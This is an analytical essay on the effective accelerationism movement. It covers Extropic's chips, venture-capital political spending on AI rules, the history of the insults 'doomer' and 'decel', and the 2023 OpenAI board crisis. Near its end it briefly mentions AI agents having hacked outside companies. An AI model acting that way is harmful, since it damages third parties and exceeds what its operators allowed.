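Extropic wants to use the random electrical noise that other chip designers try to suppress. An ordinary chip holds every bit firmly at 0 or 1, which takes energy. Programs that generate text or images need randomness, because they calculate how likely each possible output is and then pick one partly by chance. Extropic's probabilistic bit flips between 0 and 1 by itself, and engineers can adjust it to spend more time at one value. They can also connect these bits so that each affects the odds of its neighbors. Suppose they wire two bits so that the circuit's energy is 2kT lower when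 the bits match, with k and T as in Crooks's relation. Each matching pattern is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely as each mismatched one, and the bits agree about 88 percent of the time. With thousands of bits, the likely patterns could represent plausible images, and reading the chip would produce one of them without the long calculation that a digital processor needs.

Engineers can build such a circuit, but making it useful is harder. AI companies have spent years designing models around the large matrix multiplications that graphics processors do well, so Extropic needs new algorithms as well as new chips. Its first prototype was superconducting, so it worked only at very low temperatures. *AI startup Extropic emerges from stealth with superconducting processors*, published by Tom's Hardware, quotes the company's claim that its accelerators would be "many orders of magnitude" faster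 and more energy efficient than digital ones. In October 2025, Extropic presented a test chip made of ordinary silicon. Its researchers estimated that a larger version could match a graphics processor with about one ten-thousandth of the energy on a simple image task, which is much easier than running a chatbot.

In March 2026, Fortune (2026) still described Extropic as "developing" its chips. The same article mentions Unconventional AI, another startup looking for an alternative to conventional AI hardware, led by Naveen Rao, who used to run AI at Intel. Andreessen Horowitz was one of two lead investors in its first round, which raised $475 million, about 34 times as much as Extropic's. The firm was willing to fund unusual chips, but its large investment went to a startup run by an experienced chip executive with no known role in e/acc.

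No investor is known to have funded e/acc itself, though a donor could have paid for a party or supported an anonymous account without anyone finding out. There was little to fund in 2022, when the founders needed only free Twitter accounts, a Substack newsletter and spare time. Andreessen Horowitz owned part of both platforms, having led funding rounds for Substack and put $400 million into Musk's purchase of Twitter, but the movement's opponents used them too. Extropic's investors presumably paid Verdon's salary during some of the time he spent posting, but this was at most an indirect subsidy, and it came after the movement had a name and a founding text.

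Verdon had a more direct interest in the doctrine than any of these investors. In the Space with Andreessen, Verdon, speaking as Jezos, said he wanted "completely different substrates" for AI that would not depend on existing supply chains, and spoke of a responsibility to put more computing power into more hands. His company was already working on such a substrate, but because he used a pseudonym, most listeners could not have known they had this reason to be skeptical of his ideas. Masad, who asked many of the questions, later invested in the company. This does not mean that Verdon was insincere, since he may have founded the company because he believed what he said.

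### From a one-issue pledge to support for Trump

Horowitz announced the firm's political program in December 2023, two months after Andreessen's manifesto. He promised to support candidates who favored an optimistic future built on technology and to oppose those who wanted to hold back important technologies, whatever their party or other opinions. A one-issue donor can bargain with both parties because politicians can win its support without giving up their other positions. But it is hard to decide what counts as support for technology, since public research budgets and visas for foreign engineers matter as well as AI rules, and a candidate may be good on one and bad on another.

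In "The Little Tech Agenda", published in July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz argued that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to startups because large companies can shape regulations and afford to comply with them. They called startups "Little Tech" to contrast them with giants such as Google. They objected to the treatment of AI and cryptocurrency companies, to regulators who stopped large companies from buying startups, and to a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains (increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold). Their firm also opposed specific bills, including California's SB 1047.

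Later that month, the two men said on their podcast that they would support Donald Trump for president. They preferred his positions on cryptocurrency and AI to those of President Biden, whose 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. Andreessen called the tax proposal the final straw. The tax would have applied only to households worth more than $100 million, but he argued that it would ruin startups because founders and investors hold most of their wealth in shares they cannot easily sell. In October, Horowitz told employees that he would also donate to groups supporting Kamala Harris, a friend.

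Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and Sriram Krishnan, until recently a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a White House adviser on AI. But judging the candidates only on technology should have been harder than Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz suggested. Trump's first-term budgets had proposed cuts to the National Science Foundation, and in 2020 he had suspended new visas for many skilled foreign workers. Andreessen and Horowitz would presumably answer that regulation can stop a technology, whereas a smaller research budget only slows it. They may be right, but that would mean "technology" in their pledge mostly meant freedom from regulation.

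### Leading the Future and the 2026 midterms

Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Piper (2026) writes in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Fairshake simply advertised against politicians who opposed cryptocurrency, or in favor of their opponents. It spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost, and other politicians had reason to take notice. According to a news article reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, Fairshake spent $200 million in total, and a major cryptocurrency bill later became law.

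Leading the Future was an attempt to do the same for AI. It launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million, and according to Fortune (2025) its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It has one arm that supports Democrats, another that supports Republicans, and an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Its chief aim is a single set of federal AI rules that would override stricter state laws.

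This aim fits poorly with Jezos's praise for the variety of American states' pandemic policies, since by that reasoning fifty different state AI laws would be useful experiments. A startup investor could reply that the variety worth protecting is among products, and that a small company cannot afford lawyers for fifty sets of rules. That reply is reasonable, but it is based on the cost of doing business and does not rely on Fisher's theorem.

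In April 2026 the network announced that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from the writer Molly White's tracker of election spending, shows $80.8 million. Some of the difference may be pledges or money given to the nonprofit. Among the largest donors, Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported. Each gave the same amount again in early 2026, which brought their combined total to $50 million, about three-fifths of the disclosed $80.8 million. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million.

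The tracker shows $37.3 million of spending on 50 races. About $18.8 million supported Republicans and $10.3 million supported Democrats. The network spent another $8.2 million against one Democrat, Alex Bores, and nothing against any Republican. The table lists some of its larger expenditures and one smaller one, with results from *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (Axios, 2026) and *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

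| Candidate | Race | Network's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D), opposed | New York, 12th House district | $8.2 million | Lost the primary |
| Darline Graham (R), supported | South Carolina, Senate | $5.2 million | Lost in November |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D), supported | Illinois, 2nd House district | $1.4 million | Lost the primary |
| Melissa Bean (D), supported | Illinois, 8th House district | $1.1 million | Won the primary |
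| James Kingston (R), supported | Georgia, 1st House district | $1.0 million | Won the primary |
| Laurie Buckhout (R), supported | North Carolina, 1st House district | $0.5 million | Won the primary, lost in November |

Leading the Future had only limited success in New York. It spent more than a fifth of its election budget opposing Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant support from the AI company Anthropic, defended him. Estimates of what groups on his side spent range from about $15 million to $19 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and who then, Fortune (2026) reported, promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. The race did show other politicians that writing an AI law could attract millions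 of dollars in hostile advertising, but also that the other side would pay for a defense.

After that, the network became cautious and spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in seats its candidates were almost certain to win, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Graham was the main exception, and her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Observers he interviewed thought the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

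Backing candidates in safe seats also makes a committee's record look better than it is. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 percent, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A donation to a certain winner can still buy goodwill, but it does not show that the donor can change an election.

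Piper had argued in June that Fairshake's method would fail for AI. Few voters care about cryptocurrency, so a legislator who gives in to its lobby loses little support at home. Many voters care about AI, and an attack from the industry can help its target. The November results fit this explanation, and voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that day. But the results do not prove it, because Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and a network that favored Republicans would have done badly even if nobody had cared about AI. Altman, whose company's president was among the largest donors, had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million in the bank.

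### Whether the philosophy served the portfolios

Critics of Andreessen Horowitz argue that the firm benefits from a philosophy that treats rules on AI as an offense against progress, because it owns shares in AI companies and such rules could make those shares less valuable. Public Citizen, a group that monitors money in politics, calls committees modeled on Fairshake "corporate supremacist".

The size of the donations does not show whether the donors acted from self-interest or conviction. In an invented example, a strict federal law would reduce the profits on the firm's investments by $2 billion. Partners in a venture firm typically keep about a fifth of the profits, so they would lose $400 million. A political gift of $50 million would then pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a law by 12.5 percentage points, which would be a large but possible effect for one committee. A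 billionaire who simply believed that regulation causes deaths might give the same amount.

Defenders of Andreessen point out that he held these views long before e/acc existed, and he had published essays in the same spirit in 2011 and 2020. This is good evidence that he did not invent a philosophy to protect his AI investments. It is weaker evidence that the philosophy is disinterested, because he has been a venture capitalist since 2009 and rules on technology could have cost him money throughout that time. Belief may also lead to the financial interest, since people who expect technology to improve the world are more likely to become technology investors.

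The other common reply is that regulation benefits established companies and harms startups. In the same Space, Andreessen said that the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, had backfired by strengthening large incumbents. Some evidence supports this. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that, in the week after enforcement began, the sites used 15 percent fewer outside technology vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration in that market rose by 17 percent. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

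AI companies are less neatly divided than this reply suggests. Anthropic, one of the largest developers, has supported the campaign for stricter rules, as Andreessen's theory of "bootleggers" would predict. But the president of OpenAI, the best-known incumbent, is Andreessen Horowitz's main ally in the campaign against those rules, and the firm is also an investor in OpenAI. This makes it hard to present a network that depends on these donors as startups defending themselves against incumbents.

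More can be learned from cases in which the principle and the investors' own profit point in different directions. Three are on record:

- **Sales of startups.** The Little Tech Agenda complains that large companies have too much power, but also that regulators stop them from buying startups. Each purchase makes a giant bigger, and it also pays the startup's investors. The authors could answer that nobody would fund startups without the prospect of a sale, but the position happens to be the profitable one.
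- **Housing.** "It's Time to Build" criticized America for not building enough homes. In 2022, *The Atlantic* reported that Andreessen and his wife had written to officials in Atherton, California, to oppose a plan for multifamily housing there, partly because it would lower home values. When his principle threatened his own property, he did not follow it.
- **Open models.** Andreessen wanted no restrictions on open-source AI in 2023, although his firm had bought shares in OpenAI, which sold access to closed models and stood to lose from free competitors. This counts in his favor, but not by much, because many other startups in the portfolio would benefit from cheaper models.

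These cases suggest that his beliefs are real but give way fairly easily when they become expensive. Three cases are too few for a confident conclusion, and the housing letter is not about AI. The firm's internal discussions of particular bills would be better evidence, especially if they showed whether the partners first considered a bill's effect on progress or on their companies.

Congress may also provide a test of investors' motives. A federal AI law could override state laws, as Leading the Future wants, while placing requirements on every developer that OpenAI could easily afford and a small open-source project could not. Investors who mainly wanted to protect a stake in OpenAI might accept such a law, but the Little Tech Agenda would require them to oppose it.

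## "Doomer" and "decel" as names for opponents

Supporters of acceleration call their opponents "doomers" and "decels". A doomer is someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe. A decel, short for "decelerationist", is someone who wants technology slowed or restricted. The two labels do not always fit the same people. Someone can expect a catastrophe but think nobody can slow AI down, or expect no catastrophe but want to slow AI anyway to protect jobs. In practice, accelerationists use the two words almost interchangeably, and usually as insults.

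### Where the words came from

The word "doomer" is centuries old. Merriam-Webster's entry, updated in July 2025, lists two older meanings, a judge who passes sentence and a prophet of misfortune. It illustrates the second with a late sixteenth-century play by Robert Greene.

The modern word "doomer" spread on internet forums about peak oil, the point at which world oil production begins a permanent decline. In February 2005, a member of one forum sorted its best-known writers into optimists, moderates and doomers, and wrote that doomers thought it was "all over for the human race". Some members used the word for themselves. In March, a member told a self-described doomer that he could not be one, because nobody who thought effort was futile would have written a book and hundreds of posts. In August, someone started a discussion called "Being a happy doomer".

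In 2018, users of the message board 4chan turned the doomer into a cartoon character, a chain-smoking man in his early twenties who has given up on the future. Wiktionary's entry for *doomer* traces this newer sense to a meme about a "30 Year-Old Boomer", which inspired a family of characters with names ending in "-oomer". By the time e/acc began, the word could suggest a depressed young man as well as a prediction of disaster.

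"Decel" is newer as a name for a person. Engineers and doctors had long used it as an abbreviation for "deceleration", for example when a baby's heart rate drops during labor. The insult appears to come from e/acc circles. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* suggests that it also plays on "incel", short for "involuntary celibate", a label many people associate with lonely men who resent women. Jezos once complained about "doomercel people", which suggests that he heard "-cel" as an insulting suffix.

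The March 2023 Space with Andreessen and Masad contains early dated examples of both words in arguments about AI. According to diyhpl.us's transcript, Jezos described e/acc as a weapon of positivity against what "we call" the "decel psyop", and said that clever friends of his had become "completely doomerpilled". These were not the first uses, since "we call" implies that the founders already had the term, and another speaker later asked what decels were currently proposing without anyone needing to define the word.

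### From a claim about risk to a type of person

"Psyop" is short for "psychological operation", a military term for propaganda. The suffix "-pilled" means "converted" online and comes from the film *The Matrix*, in which the hero takes a pill and sees the world differently. Both expressions imply that someone else planted the belief. A listener who accepts them has little reason to examine the belief, since people usually respond to propaganda by resisting it.

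The speakers also described the sort of person they thought held such views. Jezos said that slowing things down and "vying for control" were strongly correlated and were "the same goal". But correlation does not make them the same, and people can want to slow something down without wanting to control it. Masad thought that rationalists lacked discipline in their own lives and therefore wanted a world government to supply it. "They want a daddy in control," he said. He asked whether anyone could name a rationalist who had made something useful, and Bayeslord offered *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction. These remarks about rationalists and their motives do not address whether an advanced AI system might pursue goals its developers did not intend.

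The EA Forum post *Some reasons to not say doomer* explains why a label can have this effect. It starts from an essay by the investor Paul Graham, who wrote that people cannot argue productively about anything that has become part of their identity. Someone who says "given the evidence I have, I think AI will probably go badly" can change that estimate without embarrassment, but if they are a doomer, changing their mind looks like deserting a group. People also tend to share the beliefs of those around them, so pessimists and optimists do form real clusters, which makes it easy to treat a disagreement as a contest between tribes.

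The label also covers pessimists with very different views. People in the field often state their "P(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. The post began by assuming that a doomer was someone above roughly 80 percent, but a quick poll at a party produced several other definitions. A person who puts the risk at 5 percent is much closer to Andreessen, who puts it at zero, than to someone who puts it at 95 percent. But the person at 5 percent may still want strict rules, as people do for nuclear reactors at far lower odds of disaster, and so is likely to be called a doomer too.

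### One name for many opponents

When the speaker in the Space asked what decels were proposing, Bayeslord began by citing Sam Bankman-Fried's downfall as proof that their ideology was collapsing. Masad added that effective altruists were retreating to a narrower "AGI doomerism". The speakers were using "decel", "effective altruist" and "doomer" for roughly the same people.

The words also covered people with no connection to AI safety. Masad described decels as typically rich and isolated from society, and accused the World Bank and the United Nations of keeping even basic technology from poor countries. In The New Atlantis, Asparouhova suggests that the Big Tech employee who chases promotions instead of making history would exemplify the decel within the industry. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* criticizes accelerationists for dismissing anyone concerned with ethics, safety or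 sustainability as "doomers" or "decels".

The main groups had quite different aims:

| Group | Main worry | What its members usually want |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers | Losing control of advanced systems | More safety work and, for some, a pause |
| AI ethicists | Present harms such as bias and surveillance | Rules on how companies use AI now |
| Regulators | Whatever the law assigns them, such as fraud | Companies that obey the law |
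| Degrowth advocates | Damage to the environment | Smaller economies in rich countries |

These groups often oppose one another. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, called e/acc's supporters "absolutely bonkers", but she has also attacked effective altruism for promoting what she considers a dangerous version of AI safety. Many safety researchers work for the companies that build the most advanced systems, which few degrowth advocates would do.

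An accelerationist could defend grouping these opponents together on the grounds that a rule places the same burden on a developer whoever asked for it. That argument is reasonable for someone deciding how to vote on a bill, but the grouping is less useful for answering the bill's supporters. Evidence that AI will not escape human control would not reassure someone worried about biased hiring software. Andreessen's list of enemies in the *Manifesto* has the same problem.

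Having a broadly defined enemy helped hold a varied movement together. Jezos said the old culture war was between left and right, whereas now "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death". Two people who disagreed about taxes or abortion could still agree in opposing decels. Using the word approvingly also quickly showed which side someone was on, and objecting to it probably did too, so people could take part without reading the *Notes*.

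The founders were sometimes more precise. Bayeslord described alignment work as valuable "reliability engineering" and said he only wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". Jezos said that e/acc supporters and effective altruists went to the same parties and had interesting conversations. Their personal relationships were probably less hostile than the insults, but people who knew the movement only from Twitter mostly saw the insults.

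### Into the press and the dictionaries

Both words reached general readers in November 2023, in the days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. On 19 November, Fortune published Lichtenberg's (2023) *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, whose headline described Andreessen as furious at the AI "doomer" movement. Fortune kept some distance from the word by putting it in quotation marks, but the headline also implied that the word described an organized movement.

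The next day, TechCrunch published a guide to the vocabulary, *Effective accelerationism, doomers, decels, and how to flaunt your AI priors* (2023). It describes decels as people who still want to build AI, but more carefully, which is much milder than what Jezos meant by a "decel psyop". Its example is Elon Musk, who had signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause. In the March Space, Jezos had held up Musk as a model for accelerationists, and in July, a few months after the letter, Musk publicly launched his own AI company. Musk's views on AI risk were compatible with his enthusiasm for building things, but the two-sided vocabulary had no term for someone with both.

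Cambridge Dictionary's July 2024 blog post *New words* lists "decel" and "e/acc" and illustrates "decel" with a quotation from TechCrunch. Its definition of "decel" includes no warning that the word is an insult. Merriam-Webster, however, notes that people tend to use "doomer" negatively, and one of its examples is a report on the "AI doomers" who backed a California bill.

These dates show when editors expected readers to come across the words, not how common the words were. Simple counts would not measure that reliably either, because a search for "doomer" also finds writing about oil, climate change and the 2018 meme, and a search for "decel" finds writing by engineers and obstetricians. A sound measurement would require sorting a sample of texts by meaning and separating people who used the words from people who were explaining or objecting to them.

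### Objections, adoption and retaliation

Some of the people called doomers asked others to stop using the word. *Some reasons to not say doomer* proposes "AI pessimist" for someone who expects a bad outcome and "AI concerned" for someone who thinks the risk is worth worrying about. It recommends longer descriptions, such as "people who assign 80+% to Doom", over either label. The post argues that their clumsiness is an advantage because it discourages talk about people and leaves more room for talk about evidence. It also argues that giving people a name they did not choose and mostly do not use is hostile.

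The same post acknowledges that the targets might adopt the word and make it harmless, as rationalists did with "rats". A few have tried, including Liron Shapira, who thinks AI may well destroy humanity and hosts a podcast called *Doom Debates*. Humor of this kind can make an insult less hurtful, but it doesn't solve the other problem the post identifies, because a person who proudly calls himself a doomer has still made a forecast part of his identity.

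Critics of e/acc used insults too. One writer on the EA Forum described it as a coalition of people he found very naive and people he found "basically evil", which is as much a judgment of character as anything Masad said. "Decel" was also easy to use against the accelerationists' own allies. A later 404 Media headline, *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, applied it to the president whom Andreessen and other investors had supported in 2024. By the accelerationists' own standard this was fair, since a president can slow technology by cutting research or keeping out foreign engineers as well as by regulating it.

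### Pessimism as a real harm

The best defense of "doomer" is that it names a real condition that hurts people. Jezos applied the word to his own past nihilism about the heat death of the universe, describing a "doomer rabbit hole" that physicists can fall into. He also said he had heard of friends who had died by suicide after despairing about the future. Bayeslord complained that people who warned about AI burdened others with responsibility for preventing the end of the world and then told them there was no way to do it.

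The evidence about suicide is secondhand and lacks detail, and a suicide rarely has one cause. But the wider complaint had some basis. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay proposing that his colleagues aim to "die with dignity", because he thought humanity was very unlikely to survive. Many readers took it seriously despite the April Fools' Day date, and some found it crushing. People who speak to anxious students about extinction have reason to be careful how they put it, but the distress a forecast causes does not make it less likely to be true.

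Climate activists use "doomer" in a way that fits this defense better. Merriam-Webster quotes the campaigner Genevieve Guenther, who distinguishes three kinds of doomer. Some misread the science and despair, some posture because they think only they can face the truth, and some are frustrated because they think the powerful do not care. She has some sympathy for the last group and wants to turn their frustration into action. Guenther shares the doomers' concern but criticizes them for giving up. Accelerationists mostly apply the word to people who have not given up, such as researchers who spend their careers trying to make AI safe. Even in his essay, Yudkowsky urged readers to keep improving the odds, however slightly.

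### "Doomer" in government

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and early PayPal executive, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 and used the word in that role. Struyk reports in *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears* that Sacks criticized a "doomer cult" in June of that year. He was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment to as much as 20 percent. Sacks instead expected the economy to grow by 4 or 5 percent a year, though he accepted that some workers would need retraining.

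"Doomer" now covered people who feared unemployment as well as people who feared extinction. The label was also useful in practice, because Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and Sacks described doomers as a cult that supported restrictive regulation. In August, Sacks argued on X that humans were still in control of AI. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, treated the post as part of an established controversy. By January 2026, Fortune (2026) was using "AI doomer mindset" for the view that unconstrained AI would do humanity more harm than good, which a person could hold without expecting a catastrophe.

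Sacks made a more specific accusation in November 2025, when he blamed the American public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organizations and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, chiefly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Her list of donors also included Vitalik Buterin, who had published his own defense of techno-optimism in 2023.

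The donations are real, and Weiss-Blatt makes a good case that much of the field depends on a small number of people. Sacks's further claim, that this money produced the distrust, is much weaker. His evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The polling company Ipsos had asked much the same question before ChatGPT existed and got 78 percent in China and 35 percent in the United States. So the gap already existed, and Americans became slightly more favorable during the years when warnings about extinction were most prominent. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which are not what the billionaires warn about.

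### "Effective altruist" as an insult

On 27 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, used "effective altruism" as an accusation against Anthropic (Peacock, 2026, *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*). His department wanted to use Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, and the company had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth accused it of hiding behind "sanctimonious rhetoric" and mocked its terms of service as "defective altruism". He also ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. A label associated with the fear that AI might cause extinction was now being used in a dispute about surveillance and weapons.

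Effective altruists discussed the statement on their forum under the title *Department of War*, the administration's name for the Defense Department. Several were delighted. One had "never been more proud" to belong to the movement, and another said Hegseth's line about effective altruism made their heart "leap with joy". Others were less comfortable, and one warned that effective altruists had a public relations problem with half of American politics and that taking pride in the attack would make it worse. Another pointed out that Anthropic had not rejected autonomous weapons on principle, but had said the technology was not yet reliable enough.

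That September, after Amodei and other industry leaders called for slower development, the Trump administration turned the insult into a campaign. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that Trump dismissed fears of AI as a hoax and that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The founders of e/acc had named their movement to tease effective altruists on Twitter, and four years later government officials were using memes against them. Nobody has shown that officials got the idea from e/acc, and Bankman-Fried's fraud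 and the quarrel with Anthropic would be enough to explain their choice of target.

A memo that circulated in the White House that month shows what the label was meant to suggest. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) attributes it to a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House. The adviser accuses effective altruists of building "the AI-doom pipeline" and of preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The memo also brings in veganism, abortion and rights for digital minds, without tying any of them directly to Amodei, and mentions Bankman-Fried, as Bayeslord had in 2023. According to a survey quoted in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), about 70 percent of effective altruists lean left, and most are young, white, male and highly educated, which makes it easy for opponents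 to portray them as an out-of-touch elite. Dislike of them extended beyond Trump's party. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

Unlike "doomer", "effective altruist" is a name that people chose for themselves, so we can check whether it fits. Amodei says he is not one, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, says she does not identify with the term. The company does have ties to the movement through its early staff and funders, and Daniela Amodei's husband once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety. But effective altruist money also helped to build the industry, which is odd for a movement labeled "decel". Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy, the main funder identified in Weiss-Blatt's research, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

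The label also left out too many of the people calling for caution. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported a slowdown that same month, and none of them is known as an effective altruist. Forlini suggests that the campaign may have backfired, citing a poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, but one poll cannot show that the attacks caused this concern. AI agents had recently hacked outside companies, and the heads of the largest laboratories were publicly asking to slow down, which probably worried people more than the Defense Department's posts did.

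## How the OpenAI crisis and the press made it one of two sides

For most of 2023, journalists who noticed e/acc treated it as a curiosity. On 28 July, Business Insider ran an early profile about the tag in technology leaders' Twitter profiles. Its headline, cited in Wikipedia's *Effective accelerationism*, called e/acc Silicon Valley's "favorite obscure theory about progress at all costs". In September, The Irish Times introduced it alongside 20-hour fasts and disaster bunkers as the tech elite's "latest obscure philosophy". The Information, a technology news site, published a profile in October. By 30 December, Business Insider was describing e/acc as an ideology that "has Silicon Valley split", in a passage quoted by Language Log's *Effective X*. In the last two months of the year, e/acc supporters had held a large party, OpenAI had fired and rehired its chief executive, *Forbes* had identified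 the person behind the pseudonym Beff Jezos, and a member of President Biden's cabinet had warned against the movement.

### The party of 6 November

OpenAI held its first developer conference in San Francisco on Monday 6 November. A few hours later, hundreds of people packed into a nearby nightclub for a party called "Keep AI Open". *This AI subculture's motto*, Kevin Roose's *New York Times* profile from the following month, calls it a coming-out party for e/acc. A banner read "Accelerate or Die", and another sign put "Come and Take It" on a diagram of a neural network. Texan settlers flew that motto in 1835 under a picture of a cannon that the Mexican army wanted back, and American gun owners still use it. The sign therefore implied that the government might try to take AI models as it might try to take guns.

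Io Dodds reported in *The Independent* article *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that Verdon's company, Extropic, co-sponsored the event. Grimes played a DJ set. She said she deeply disagreed with the movement's ideas but wanted to perform in "enemy territory" to encourage discussion.

The party's name was also a fairly pointed comment on OpenAI, which sold access to closed models, but eleven days later many e/acc supporters sided with its chief executive, Sam Altman.

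### Five days at OpenAI

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Its duty was to the mission of making sure that AGI benefits humanity, not to investors. Quillette (2023) lists its six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside it: Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

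On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman on a video call without Brockman present. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company. They said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

The board first put Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, in charge. On Sunday it replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who had said he wanted AI development to slow down. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it, and tweeted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and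 Sutskever gave up their seats, and D'Angelo kept his.

### Why it looked like altruists against accelerationists

Within hours, e/acc supporters blamed Altman's firing on "doomers." Dodds quotes a young AI entrepreneur, Christian Lewis, who called it a "doomer terrorist opening salvo" that evening. Andreessen tweeted "E/Acc!", and Verdon, still known to the public only as Jezos, wrote that no one would ever trust doomers again.

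Business leaders soon said similar things. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "torched $80B of value", as Roberts (2023) reported in Fortune. In *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Vinod Khosla, who had money at stake as OpenAI's first venture investor, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Altman's advisers helped spread this version. According to a 2026 investigation in *The New Yorker* by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, they built a public case for his return while the board stayed silent, and one of them, the crisis-communications manager Chris Lehane, has insisted that rogue effective altruists staged a coup.

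The explanation had some basis. In an EA Forum discussion, *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, a commenter pointed out that two of the four remaining directors had ties to effective altruism. McCauley sat on the board of a British effective altruist charity, and Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy. The choice of Shear also seemed to fit the explanation.

Journalists had to explain a baffling event quickly, and a conflict between altruists and accelerationists gave them a ready explanation. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* divided the industry into "doomers", many of them influenced by effective altruism, and "boomers", whose worldview it called e/acc. It put Andreessen at the head of the boomers and listed Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, among people who seemed to sympathize, because he had argued for lighter regulation. By this account,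 a movement that had begun with four Twitter users included much of the opposition to AI rules.

The Free Press went furthest, describing a fight "over the soul of Silicon Valley" that had left the e/accs in control. It reported, citing only one unnamed source, that almost all the employees who had threatened to quit were "of the e/acc mindset". E/acc did have at least one supporter at OpenAI, Will DePue, who had designed its logo.

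Two OpenAI executives had already contradicted this story. On the Saturday, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the cause was a breakdown in communication, not safety practices. On the Monday, Shear wrote that he had checked before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Neither gave any details.

### What the directors have said since

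The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the decision to remove Altman came from a loss of trust between him and the previous directors, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

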